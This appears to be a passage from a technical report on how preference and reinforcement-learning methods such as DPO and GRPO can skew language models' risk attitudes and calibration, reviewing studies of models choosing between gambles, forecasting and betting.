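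With the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, RePO had a win rate of 60% on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares answers, while DPO had 34%. On the MATH benchmark, RePO solved 66% of the problems and DPO solved 57%. RePO's results were closer to those of KTO, a method based on prospect theory. RePO did better on AlpacaEval 2, but KTO solved slightly more of the MATH problems (67%).

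These gains don't show that RePO removes luck from the labels. In the mathematics data, a correct final answer was always preferred, so a lucky guess ranked above careful reasoning with a slip at the end. Kim and colleagues argue that people often prefer a choice that would have turned out well in most circumstances to one that happened to earn more, but the experiments on outcome bias suggest that people often don't. A label can reflect the result even if the learner treats it as a judgment of the decision. For example, if judges had compared results and preferred gamble A 79% of the time, a learner that interpreted those labels as decision regret would treat taking the sure 10 as the mistake.

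## What happens when each answer is scored against others in its group?

Subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward doesn't change an agent's attitude to risk, as long as each reward depends only on its own answer. But GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards in the group. In small groups, this can discard the size of wins and losses, so the agent learns to win as often as possible, regardless of how much it wins or loses.

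### How GRPO scores an answer

Developers have used GRPO to train reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each prompt, the model samples K answers, and a program or a reward model gives them rewards r₁ to r_K. Each answer then gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Suppose two of the four answers in a group take a sure 10, one takes gamble A and gets 12, and one takes A and loses 40. The mean is −2 and the standard deviation is about 22. The advantages are 0.55 for each sure 10, 0.64 for the win and −1.73 for the loss.

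GRPO also limits how far the model can move in one update and penalises it for drifting from a reference model. The calculations below leave out both.

### Why subtracting the mean is harmless

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that subtracting the group's mean is the same, apart from a constant, as subtracting the average reward of the other answers:

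rᵢ − mean = (K − 1)/K × (rᵢ − average of the others)

The model samples the other answers independently, so their average reward doesn't depend on the option chosen in answer i. Subtracting it lowers the score of every option by the same expected amount. The expected advantage of an option is therefore (K − 1)/K × (Q − V), where Q is the option's average reward and V is the average reward under the current policy.

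If an agent takes A half the time and the sure 10 otherwise, V is 8.4. In groups of two, the expected advantage without division is (6.8 − 8.4)/2 = −0.8 for A and +0.8 for the sure 10, so the agent learns to refuse A, as it should. The expected advantage depends only on expected values, which is also why regret in proportion to the amount missed leaves a ranking by expected value unchanged.

### What division does in a group of two

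When a group has two answers, each reward differs from the mean by half the gap between the two rewards, and the standard deviation is also half the gap. Dividing each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation therefore gives +1 for the better answer and −1 for the worse one. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) derives this result and shows that training then favours whichever answer is more likely to earn the higher reward.

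Gamble A therefore has an average advantage of +0.8 against an answer that takes the sure 10, and gamble B has an average advantage of −0.8. These equal their win-counting scores. Pairs in which both answers take the same option cancel out on average, so the agent learns to take A and refuse B.

The division causes the mistake, since a model can learn to weigh stakes correctly from only two answers. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) trains a model so that the change in its relative preference for two answers predicts the difference between their rewards. For A and the sure 10, this difference is +2 nine times in ten and −50 otherwise. A least-squares fit would predict the average, −3.2, so the model would shift its preference from A toward the sure 10.

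### Do larger groups fix it?

As a group grows, its mean and standard deviation approach fixed values. Vojnovic and Yun show that in the limit, GRPO again ranks answers by expected reward. But the group sizes that Bay and Yearick describe as conventional, 8 and 16, are far too small for that result to hold for these gambles.

The table gives the average advantage of an answer that takes the gamble, assuming the agent gambles in half its answers and each gamble's outcome is drawn independently. These figures are calculated from GRPO's formula, not measured in training. The correct sign is negative for A and positive for B.

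| Group size | Gamble A | Gamble B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| 8 | +0.51 | −0.50 |
| 16 | +0.30 | −0.27 |
| 32 | +0.06 | −0.02 |
| 64 | −0.09 | +0.15 |

GRPO reduces the penalty for a large loss because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which the loss itself increases. Suppose that in a group of eight answers, four take the sure 10 and four take gamble A. If all four gambles pay 12, the standard deviation is 1 and their advantages add up to +4. If one of them loses 40 instead, the standard deviation rises to about 17 and the four gambles' advantages add up to only −1.3. Without the division, the totals would be +4 and −22.

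Even groups of 64 don't fully solve the problem, because the result also depends on how often the agent gambles. If only one answer in the group gambles and the rest take the sure 10, its advantage is √(K − 1) if it wins and −√(K − 1) if it loses, whatever the stakes. An agent that rarely gambles therefore learns from how often the gamble wins rather than how much it wins, at almost any practical group size. With groups of 64, an agent that started from an even mix would settle at taking A in about 28% of its answers. An agent that started by taking B in only a fifth of its answers would learn to stop taking it.

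### Pass-or-fail rewards keep the ranking

When every reward is either 0 or 1, counting wins ranks options correctly. In a group of two, if one option passes with probability p and the other with probability q, the first wins with probability p(1 − q) and loses with probability q(1 − p). The difference is p − q, so the option with the higher success rate wins more often than it loses.

The same holds for larger groups if luck affects each answer independently. Whatever the other answers scored, a pass gets a higher advantage than a fail, so the option that passes more often has the higher average advantage. The division can reverse the ranking here only if rewards vary in size beyond pass or fail, as they do for A and B. Applying a pass mark to a graded score can still create the wrong objective, but that problem comes from the pass mark, not the division.

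Experiments in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) fit this pattern, although they didn't test gambles. Removing the division by the standard deviation improved results when rewards were graded and noisy, but made little difference on mathematics problems with pass-or-fail rewards. The paper's explanation is that the division magnifies noise when the true differences between answers are small.

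Even with pass-or-fail rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation changes how much each prompt matters. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias and removes the division. According to Bay and Yearick, GRPO with large groups maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts, where p is the success rate on a prompt, instead of the average of p itself. This gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts. On a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems, they calculate that the division raises these prompts' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%.

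This can matter when one habit affects several prompts. Suppose a habit raises the success rate on a hard problem from 1% to 5% but lowers it on an easier one from 50% to 45%. The average success rate falls by half a percentage point. On the arcsine scale, however, the gain is 0.25 and the loss is 0.10, so GRPO would reinforce the habit. This distorts the agent's preference about which problems to solve, which is different from giving it a taste for risk.

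### When every answer faces the same luck

Larger groups help with A and B only because each answer's outcome is drawn independently. Suppose instead that each answer is a decision about whether to buy the same share, and one later price is used to score them all. Every decision to buy then gets the same result, so the group contains only two different rewards, and the division completely removes the size of the gap between them. If the share pays like gamble A, buying comes out ahead 90% of the time, and the agent learns to buy it however large the group is.

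*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) reports a closely related problem in models trained to forecast uncertain events. For each question, the model gives several probabilities, which are all scored against the same outcome. Each forecast's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. On average, this reward is highest when the forecast states the true probability.

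If an event has a true probability of 70%, a forecast of 90% scores 0.25 more than a forecast of 70% when the event happens and 1.10 less when it doesn't. The 90% forecast scores 0.15 less on average, so the average score correctly favors the 70% forecast. But the 90% forecast scores higher seven times in ten, so GRPO with groups of two gives it an average advantage of +0.4. Like gamble A, overconfidence usually brings a small gain and sometimes a larger loss.

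The first experiment used 10,000 invented questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. A minimal model could choose any whole percentage from 1% to 99%. In the second experiment, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a measured feature of cells. Bereket and Leskovec tested it on gene disruptions it hadn't seen in training. The table shows the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

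| Training method | Invented questions | Gene data |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| Leave-one-out (subtracts the others' average) | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO (subtracts a learned estimate of the reward) | 0.005 | 0.038 |

On the invented questions, GRPO pushed forecasts to 1% when the true probability was below one half and to 99% when it was above. But all four methods were about equally good at predicting which outcome was more likely, with an accuracy of 75%, so testing accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

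Bereket and Leskovec explain the overconfidence by comparing the true advantage of a forecast with the one that GRPO estimates. If p is the true probability and p̂ is the forecast, GRPO's estimate is approximately

p × [r(p̂, 1) − μ₁] / σ₁ + (1 − p) × [r(p̂, 0) − μ₀] / σ₀

Here r(p̂, 1) is the reward if the event happens and r(p̂, 0) is the reward if it doesn't. The mean rewards of the model's forecasts in each case are μ₁ and μ₀, and the typical standard deviations within a group are σ₁ and σ₀. The true advantage is the same expression without σ₁ and σ₀.

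When most forecasts are above one half, their rewards differ more if the event doesn't happen than if it does. For example, the rewards for forecasts of 80% and 90% differ by 0.12 if it happens and by 0.69 if it doesn't. So σ₀ is larger than σ₁, and the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than it shrinks the reward for being right. The model becomes more confident, which makes the imbalance worse. Without the division, the two cases keep their true weights, and the expected estimate is (K − 1)/K times the true advantage.

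These experiments measured stated probabilities, so they don't show how the models would choose between gambles. But an agent that acted on such forecasts would misjudge the odds, because GRPO changes the objective to reward overconfident forecasts, even when the model has seen enough outcomes to make accurate ones.

Developers who want a particular attitude to risk can build it in explicitly. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) replaces GRPO's advantage with one derived from a chosen risk-sensitive objective. The paper leaves out the division by the standard deviation because of the bias it introduces.

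### When the reward depends on the other answers

Subtracting the mean is harmless only if an answer can't affect the rewards of the others. Answers do affect each other's rewards when developers reward variety, because each answer's bonus then depends on what else is in the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that subtracting the mean then changes the objective, even without the division.

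Gao and colleagues separate an answer's own expected reward from its externality, which is its effect on the total reward of the other answers. To raise the group's average reward, training should add the two together. GRPO instead gives the externality a weight of −1/(K − 1), where K is the group size, so the weight is −1 in groups of two and −1/7 in groups of eight. An answer therefore scores higher when it lowers the rewards of the others. They call this a zero-sum tournament, because each answer's score is its reward minus the average reward of the rest, and these differences add up to zero.

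For example, suppose two answers each have a quality of 0.8, and the reward triples when they differ. Two different answers earn 2.4 each, while two identical ones earn 0.8 each. In both cases, each reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero. Training with groups of two therefore cannot make the model more likely to give different answers, even though they earn more.

Gao and colleagues tested the theory on opinion surveys. The model Qwen3.5-9B answered as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, and the reward encouraged it to match that country's distribution of answers. When GRPO used two answers per question, the model collapsed onto the majority answer, and the squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. With eight answers, the error was 0.18, only slightly better than the starting point.

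The corrected method, Team-GRPO, compares the group's average reward with and without each answer, and credits the answer with K times the difference. It reduced the error to 0.08 with groups of two or eight. On a test of open-ended writing, a model trained using Team-GRPO with groups of two gave an average of 4.6 distinct answers in ten attempts, compared with 2.7 for GRPO and 4.3 for the untrained model.

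Gao and colleagues study diversity, not risk, so a collapse onto the majority answer is not evidence that GRPO makes agents cautious. Their theory does apply to an answer's win rate, the share of the group it beats, which matters for gambles. They cite Pref-GRPO, a method for training image generators that uses win rates as rewards. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rates in a group always add up to the same total, so no policy can raise the group's average. GRPO still trains each answer to win more often, and gives this goal K/(K − 1) times the weight it would have without subtracting the group's mean.

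Gao and colleagues call this harmless when the win rate is the only reward, which is reasonable if a better image reliably wins. With gambles, the same reward would teach an agent to take A and refuse B at any group size. Removing the division would not help, because the reward doesn't reflect the size of the stakes. Team-GRPO would not help either, because taking an answer out of the group leaves the average win rate at one half. Every advantage would then be zero, and the agent would learn nothing.

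### Looking for the answer that no rival beats

Some developers deliberately train on win rates because human preferences between answers can be circular. People may prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A. A model that gives each answer a single reward, such as the Bradley-Terry model, cannot represent these preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general preference model, which gives each answer a list of numbers and calculates a score for each pair from the two lists. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the score, as in Fishburn's utility theory. On a test of circular preferences, the general preference model was almost perfectly accurate, while Bradley-Terry models did no better than guessing.

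With circular preferences, there may be no best answer to aim for. One solution that Zhang and colleagues describe is to treat training as a game between two policies:

max over π, min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

The solution is a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. If preferences form a cycle, this policy may have to mix several answers. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO with groups of two has the same kind of reward, because it scores an answer by its chance of beating another answer from the current policy.

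Whether this approach handles gambles correctly depends on what training averages, as with ordinary reward models. If the preference model sees the results and its scores are proportional to differences in points, averaging the scores over chance outcomes makes the agent refuse A. The game above instead averages probabilities of winning, so A beats the guaranteed 10 points 79% of the time, as it did with judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model.

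*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin et al., 2026) combines a general preference model with GRPO. It splits preferences into three dimensions, scores each answer on each dimension by how far it beats the rest of its group, and divides each dimension's scores by their standard deviation. This prevents one dimension, such as length, from dominating, but it also brings back the division that can hide large losses. The preference model also represents each answer as a vector of fixed magnitude, which limits how much any single comparison can count, however bad the result.

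Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their method had a length-adjusted win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size. But a win rate doesn't measure stakes either, so it can't show whether a method takes account of them.

Suppose an agent can choose among the sure 10 and all four gambles, and training selects the option that wins at least as often as it loses against each of the others. That option is D, which usually gives 12. D beats B 89% of the time, although B averages 22.2 points and D only 10.88.

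## Do language models show regret or comparison effects in risky choices?

Some language models favour options that usually come out ahead, much as a win-counting agent would, but no experiment has shown that training on hindsight comparisons causes this. Models could also have learned this preference from human writing, and a model that shows it in a short quiz may not show it when working as an agent.

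### Slot machines that usually win

In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral play imaginary slot machines. The machines were first grouped in fixed pairs, and a model repeatedly chose one machine from a pair, with a prompt that listed what both machines had paid each time. It then chose between machines from different pairs, without further feedback. The models' weights never changed, so anything the models learned came from the list in the prompt.

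One of the five tasks used these pairs:

| Gamble | Sure payoff | Gamble's expected value | Usual winner | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 (80%) or $10 (20%) | $20 | $22 | Gamble | Gamble |
| $27 (80%) or $12 (20%) | $26 | $24 | Gamble | Sure $26 |
| $27 (80%) or $42 (20%) | $28 | $30 | Sure $28 | Gamble |
| $29 (80%) or $44 (20%) | $34 | $32 | Sure $34 | Sure $34 |

The pair with the sure $26 is structured like gamble A against a sure 10, and the pair with the sure $28 is structured like gamble B. In the final test, a player who knew the averages would have chosen a usual winner over a usual loser half the time. The models did so 58% of the time, and 72% when the prompt had also stated how the two results compared in each round.

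The bias also appeared where risk hardly mattered. In another task, one machine paid about $18 and had always appeared beside a $15 machine, while another paid about $33 and had appeared beside a $36 machine. Somebody who remembers only which machine did better in each pair will choose the $18 machine over the $33 one. A perfect player would have chosen the machines that usually did better in their original pairs in 62.5% of such tests. The models chose them in 72% of tests, and in 93% when the comparisons were spelled out. Over all five tasks, spelling out the comparisons raised the models' accuracy on the original pairs from 75% to 82% but lowered it on new pairings from 77% to 73%.

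Hayes and colleagues fitted these choices with a learning rule that values a payoff partly by its size and partly by how it compared with the other machine's payoff. With two machines, the comparison part gives 1 to the better result and 0 to the worse one, which is win-counting. Its average weight was 0.13 with the plain prompt and 0.26 with the comparisons. In the running example, a learner with either weight would take A and refuse B, because it would take A once the weight passed about 0.07 and refuse B once it passed about 0.10.

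The models are now old, and the prompt told them not to explain their answers. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, asking models to estimate each machine's expected payoff before choosing almost removed the bias.

### Good news about the chosen machine

*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) reports a different asymmetry in Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model. The model played slot machines that paid 50 cents or nothing. Under the rule that best fit its choices, its estimate for the machine it had chosen moved 87% of the way towards the new payoff when the result was better than expected, but only 10% of the way when it was worse.

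In the running example, an agent that learned this way would value gamble A at 11.3 on average, B at about 78, C at about 19 and D at 11.9. It would therefore take every gamble, although taking A and C would be a mistake. This extrapolates from a rule measured on very small payoffs, but it shows that an agent can come to favor gambles without comparing them with anything.

When the prompt also showed what the rejected machine would have paid, the asymmetry reversed for that machine. Claude learned more from the rejected machine's disappointing results than from its good ones. This does not fit well with regret, because a chooser who dwells on missed gains should react strongly when the rejected machine pays out, and Claude gave those payouts less weight. Schubert and colleagues call the pattern confirmation bias, because the model learned most from results that supported its choice. The pattern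 disappeared when somebody else made the choice. The extra information still reduced the average shortfall in the final round from 0.07 to 0.02 points.

People show the pattern too, but it need not come from copying them. Simple agents that the researchers trained only to earn rewards in such games also developed it.

### A regret formula fitted to newer models

When the odds are stated, reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, choose more like an agent that maximises expected value than conversational models or people do. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave three pairs of gambles to 20 language models and 360 people, with versions for gains and for losses. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.86 or more with those of an expected-value maximiser. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models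 such as GPT-4.1, and 0.14 for people.

The researchers then fitted two formulas to the choices. One was a version of prospect theory. The other was a regret formula in which the difference between two payoffs counts once in proportion and again raised to a fitted power. The correlations between each formula's predictions and the choices made from stated odds were:

| Chooser | Prospect theory | Regret formula |
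|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | −0.26 |
| People | 0.79 | −0.24 |

This result is weaker evidence against regret than it looks, because the test was not a fair one. The formula appears to pair one gamble's prize with the other's, and zero with zero. It would then leave out the most regrettable case, in which the rejected gamble pays and the chosen one does not. Also, nothing in the prompts suggested that the model would ever learn what the rejected gamble had paid.

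The choices themselves are more informative. If the two gambles in each pair are independent, the rules from the running example predict:

| First option | Second option | Expected value | Win-counting | Amplified regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (33%) or 0 | 96 (34%) or 0 | First | First | First |
| 5,000 (80%) or 0 | Sure 3,500 | First | First | Second |
| 7 (10%) or 0 | 4 (20%) or 0 | Second | Second | First |

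The reasoning models' choices therefore count against amplified regret. They cannot count against win-counting, which makes the same three choices as expected value.

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, tested nine chat models on even-chance gambles, which have the opposite limitation. When a gamble is equally likely to do better or worse than a sure amount, amplified regret can't be distinguished from expected-value maximisation because both favour the option with the higher expected value, while a win-counting agent is indifferent. GPT-5.2, GPT-5 nano, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less, which pure win-counting cannot explain. A model that mixed expected value with some win-counting, as the older models seemed to do, would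 pass both tests, but gambles structured like A and B would reveal the win-counting.

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how happy or unhappy each amount would make them. When a model rated one amount at a time, it gave even small sums nearly extreme ratings. When two of the models rated all the amounts together, their ratings became almost proportional to the money. Putting outcomes side by side can therefore make a model's valuations more linear. This is only limited evidence about regret, because the models were comparing possible amounts, not a result with a missed alternative.

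Language models still had more trouble learning from past results than using stated odds. When Ge and colleagues replaced the odds with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs from both options, every leading model's choices moved away from expected value. The conversational models moved much further than most of the reasoning models.

### Risk-taking differs from model to model

Language models do not share a single attitude to risk. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, compared five models with 360 people. In one task, a coin was hidden in one of ten red or blue boxes, and the player bet on the colour of its box after seeing how many there were of each. People bet more as the odds improved, whereas OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% of the maximum whether the odds were 6 to 4 or 9 to 1. Gemini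 1.5 Pro usually bet less than 30%.

In that task, every bet on the more common colour gains points on average, so an agent told to maximise expected points should bet as much as possible. Heavy betting is therefore not a distortion. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest scores.

A card game in the same study comes closer to testing for win-counting. Two of its four decks had the same good long-run value, but one gave frequent small penalties and the other gave less frequent penalties. The models did not all respond to penalty frequency in the same way. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini preferred the deck that penalised them less often, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred the other. People chose the two about equally.

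### Comparing models before and after training

If hindsight training caused any of these effects, models' behavior should change when they go through it. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared models at different stages of training. They gave the models a 13-question personal finance survey, where a higher score means more willingness to take risks, and a large set of choices between lotteries. They then looked for the utility curve that best predicted each model's lottery choices.

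| Model | Type | Survey score | Choices the best curve predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pre-trained only | 27.8 | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 25.6 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pre-trained only | 26.9 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 22.7 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Specialised in mathematics | 27.8 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 24.9 | 60% |

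All six scores fall in the survey's "average" band. The instruction-tuned models were slightly more cautious than the pre-trained models they came from, and their choices fitted a utility curve better. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choices of pre-trained and preference-trained models fit every curve they tried less closely.

An average score on this survey doesn't mean an agent is risk neutral. One question offers $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. The last option counts as the riskiest, but it has the highest expected value, at $5,000, so a risk-neutral agent would choose it and get the top score on that question.

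The comparison also can't isolate which part of training mattered. Instruction tuning changes the examples, the style of answer and the amount of training at once, and Meta also used preference comparisons to train the Llama instruction model. Those preference comparisons mostly concern which answer reads better or is more correct, and few of them show a judge how a gamble turned out.

The open Olmo 3 models allow a finer comparison because their developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. Ge and colleagues tested them after supervised fine-tuning (imitation of good answers), after DPO and after RL, and found no systematic effect of the last two stages. With stated odds, the 7-billion-parameter instruction model's utility curve had a fitted exponent (1 means risk-neutral) of 0.88 at all three stages. The reasoning version's exponent rose from 1.27 to 1.33 after DPO and stayed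 there. With lists of payoffs, the estimates moved more, but some were too imprecise to use, including one with a confidence interval from 1.45 to 54.5.

That is the closest thing to a test of whether preference training distorts risk attitudes, and it found no distortion. But theory gives little reason to expect one here, because comparison within a group ranks options correctly when text earns a pass-or-fail reward and chance plays no part after the model has written its answer. To find a distortion, researchers would have to study models whose training rewards depended on luck.

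Training can change a model's attitude to risk when developers target a particular one. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two levels of risk aversion. On choices it had not seen in training, the model's estimated risk aversion was 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045 and 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001. The training specified how strongly the model should prefer each option, so it involved no hindsight.

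### Copying what people do

Some of the biases exist before any fine-tuning, which suggests that they come from the text models first learn from. Hayes and colleagues tested Gemma-7B, a model with no instruction or preference training. With the plain prompt, it learned little and showed no clear bias, choosing the usual winners 61% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a perfect player. When the prompt spelled out the comparisons, it chose them 91% of the time. Marks and Vollberg found that a pre-trained Llama model, like most of the chat models, rated gains more intensely than equal losses, though they treat this result as preliminary.

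A bias in a pre-trained model shows that hindsight training is not necessary for it. It doesn't show that such training adds nothing.

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, propose that models imitate the behaviour people report, even when the report calls it a mistake. They tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. In one experiment, the model read invented results in which people were either loss-averse or keen on gains, then decided whether to accept coin-flip bets. Qwen weighted losses 1.74 times as heavily as gains after reading about loss-averse people, and about 0.93 times as heavily after reading about gain-seekers. The number of participants in the invented results, 10,583 or 43, made almost no difference.

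The researchers then used real papers. According to one abstract, people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains; according to another, only 1.07 times.

| What the model read | GPT-4o's weight on losses | Qwen's weight on losses |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract reporting 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract reporting 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

With no abstract, GPT-4o's weight was 1.09. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about human biases could become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models. But the prompt in this experiment told the models to answer using only the information provided, so a model that behaved like the people in the abstract may simply have been following instructions.

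Another experiment avoids that problem. The prompt said that two currencies were worth the same, and that people had chosen 28 units of one over 26 of the other. Anyone would choose the larger amount, so the choice is no evidence that either currency is better. Both models still came to favour the currency that people had chosen. They did so less when it cost them money, which suggests that they weighed expected value as well as imitating people.

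These results all concern how a model responds to text in its prompt. Yechiam and Tarabeih did not compare models trained with and without reports of human bias, so they have not shown that such reports in the training data produce the biases in ordinary use. They also did not vary any hindsight signal.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have changed only the comparison signal and then measured how a model chooses between gambles. The GRPO forecasting experiments come closest. They compared training with and without division by the standard deviation, but they measured stated probabilities rather than choices. Kim and colleagues compared DPO with their regret-based method only on the quality of answers.

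Researchers could test this by training three copies of one model on the same gambles for the same number of updates. The first copy's reward would be the points it won. The second's would depend only on whether its choice beat the rejected option, and the third's would be the squared difference between the two outcomes, with its sign kept. All three would then choose among new gambles shaped like A, B, C and D, some with the odds stated and some without. If the copies chose differently even when the odds were stated, training would have changed their preferences and not just their estimates of the odds.

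### Letting models choose their own stakes

Evidence about agents comes mostly from games in which the model decides how much to risk. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six small or mid-sized models $100 and let them bet on a slot machine. The machine paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so each bet lost 10% on average and the best strategy was to stop immediately.

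When every bet was $10, between 0% and 3% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 72% when the model could bet anything from $5 to $100. Larger bets can ruin a player faster, so the researchers also compared a fixed stake with the freedom to bet any amount up to that stake. When free to choose, three models bet less each time but kept playing, and their average bankruptcy rate was still 7 to 45 percentage points higher than with the fixed stake.

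A further test with Llama-3.1-8B separated the freedoms:

| Who sets the stake | Games that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| The game, at $70 every round | 2% |
| The model, once, up to $70 | 5% |
| The model, every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| The model, every round, up to $100 | 80% |

Lee and colleagues take this to mean that the danger lies in choosing again after a loss, but part of the gap has simpler explanations. In a related comparison, the model often placed no bet when the stake was fixed. Also, a player who starts with $100 and loses a $70 bet has too little left for another $70 bet.

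Setting a profit target had a separate effect in a second game, where the models could leave or choose among three investments that differed in risk and all lost money on average. Asking a model to set its own target raised bankruptcies from about 19% to 36%, while telling it to maximise its reward made no difference. Models that set a target also made a larger share of their choices in the riskiest investment, which lost no more on average than the safest one.

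This resembles training with a success threshold that the safe option cannot reach. A model that leaves with its $100 misses a $300 target, and because the game loses money on average, large bets give the best chance of reaching it. Staking the whole $100 on the slot machine triples it 30% of the time, while betting $10 at a time reaches $300 only about 8% of the time. Large bets therefore make sense for a model that is trying only to reach its target. But the models also raised their targets during play in nearly half of those games, which a fixed target does not explain.

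The study shows that comparing a balance with a target can make agents take more risk. It doesn't show regret, because nobody told the models what a rejected investment would have paid. It also doesn't show where the tendency came from, because the comparison with a goal happened in the prompt, not in training.

### Agents that bet on football

Tests with newer agents suggest that some apparent risk-taking is just poor execution. *KellyBench* (2026) has agents manage a betting bankroll over a long period. Nearly all discussed the Kelly rule, which sets each stake according to the bettor's advantage to maximize the bankroll's long-run growth, but many then bet flat or round amounts instead. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct version of the rule but never called it because of repeated formatting errors. It eventually staked about £114,000, 98% of its remaining money, on one match between Burnley and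 Luton by accident.

The plan in Kimi's reasoning and code was far more cautious than its stake suggests. A researcher who saw only the stake would conclude that Kimi was risk-seeking.

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) followed four agents through the tournament's 104 matches. Gemini staked an average of $84 out of a possible $100, which made its bankroll the most volatile. The correlation between stake and confidence was 0.85 for Grok, compared with 0.54 for Gemini and 0.53 for ChatGPT. Claude bet against the market 58% of the time and was the only agent to lose money overall.

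Claude's losses seem to come more from misjudging the odds than from a taste for gambling, since it trusted its own forecasts over the market's. The record is also short, covering only one tournament. These agents differ in training, prompts and tools, and neither benchmark varied what they learned about the bets they rejected, so the results cannot link the differences in staking to hindsight.

### Are lottery questions a test of memory?

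Models' training data includes many discussions of gambles, so their answers may reflect published psychology rather than how they would act. For example, the choice between an 80% chance of 5,000 and a sure 3,500 closely follows a famous problem from the paper that introduced prospect theory. Ge and colleagues changed the numbers to make memorisation less likely, and Li and colleagues reworded their tasks and changed the payoffs. But a model can recognise the type of problem without having seen the exact figures.

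A language model can also act out a role. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT-4.1 gamble under different economic identities, which strongly affected how long it played and how much risk it took. Its beliefs hardly changed with its results, and the emotions it described often had no bearing on its bets. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) raises the same doubt about the St. Petersburg game, in which people offer only small sums for a bet with an infinite expected value. A model that also offers a small sum may have reasons quite unlike a person's.

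The models cannot only be recalling textbook findings, because they often fail to reproduce them. The standard estimate is that people weigh losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. In the choices Marks and Vollberg gave to models, the estimates ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. When Lee and colleagues added to the prompt an example of a player who kept raising the stakes, bankruptcies rose in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule. Direct copying from the prompt is therefore unlikely to explain their results, though the models could still be drawing on stories about gamblers from their training.

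Memory may hide a distortion as well as create one. A model that recognises a textbook lottery can calculate the expected value and answer correctly, whatever habits it has learned from its rewards. The agents in KellyBench could explain how to size a bet but still failed to do it. A better test would leave out the word "gamble" and put the risk in ordinary work. For example, the model could choose between a slow, reliable tool and a fast one that occasionally fails, with the choice affecting how well the task goes.

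## What changes when the bad outcome is rare and very costly?

Rare, large losses can lead an agent to take too much risk or too little. An agent that considers only how often it wins will accept a gamble that rarely loses, however large the loss. An agent whose judges punish a single large loss too heavily will refuse gambles worth taking, such as D, which gains 12 points 99 times in 100 and loses 100 points otherwise.

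### Larger losses take longer to learn about

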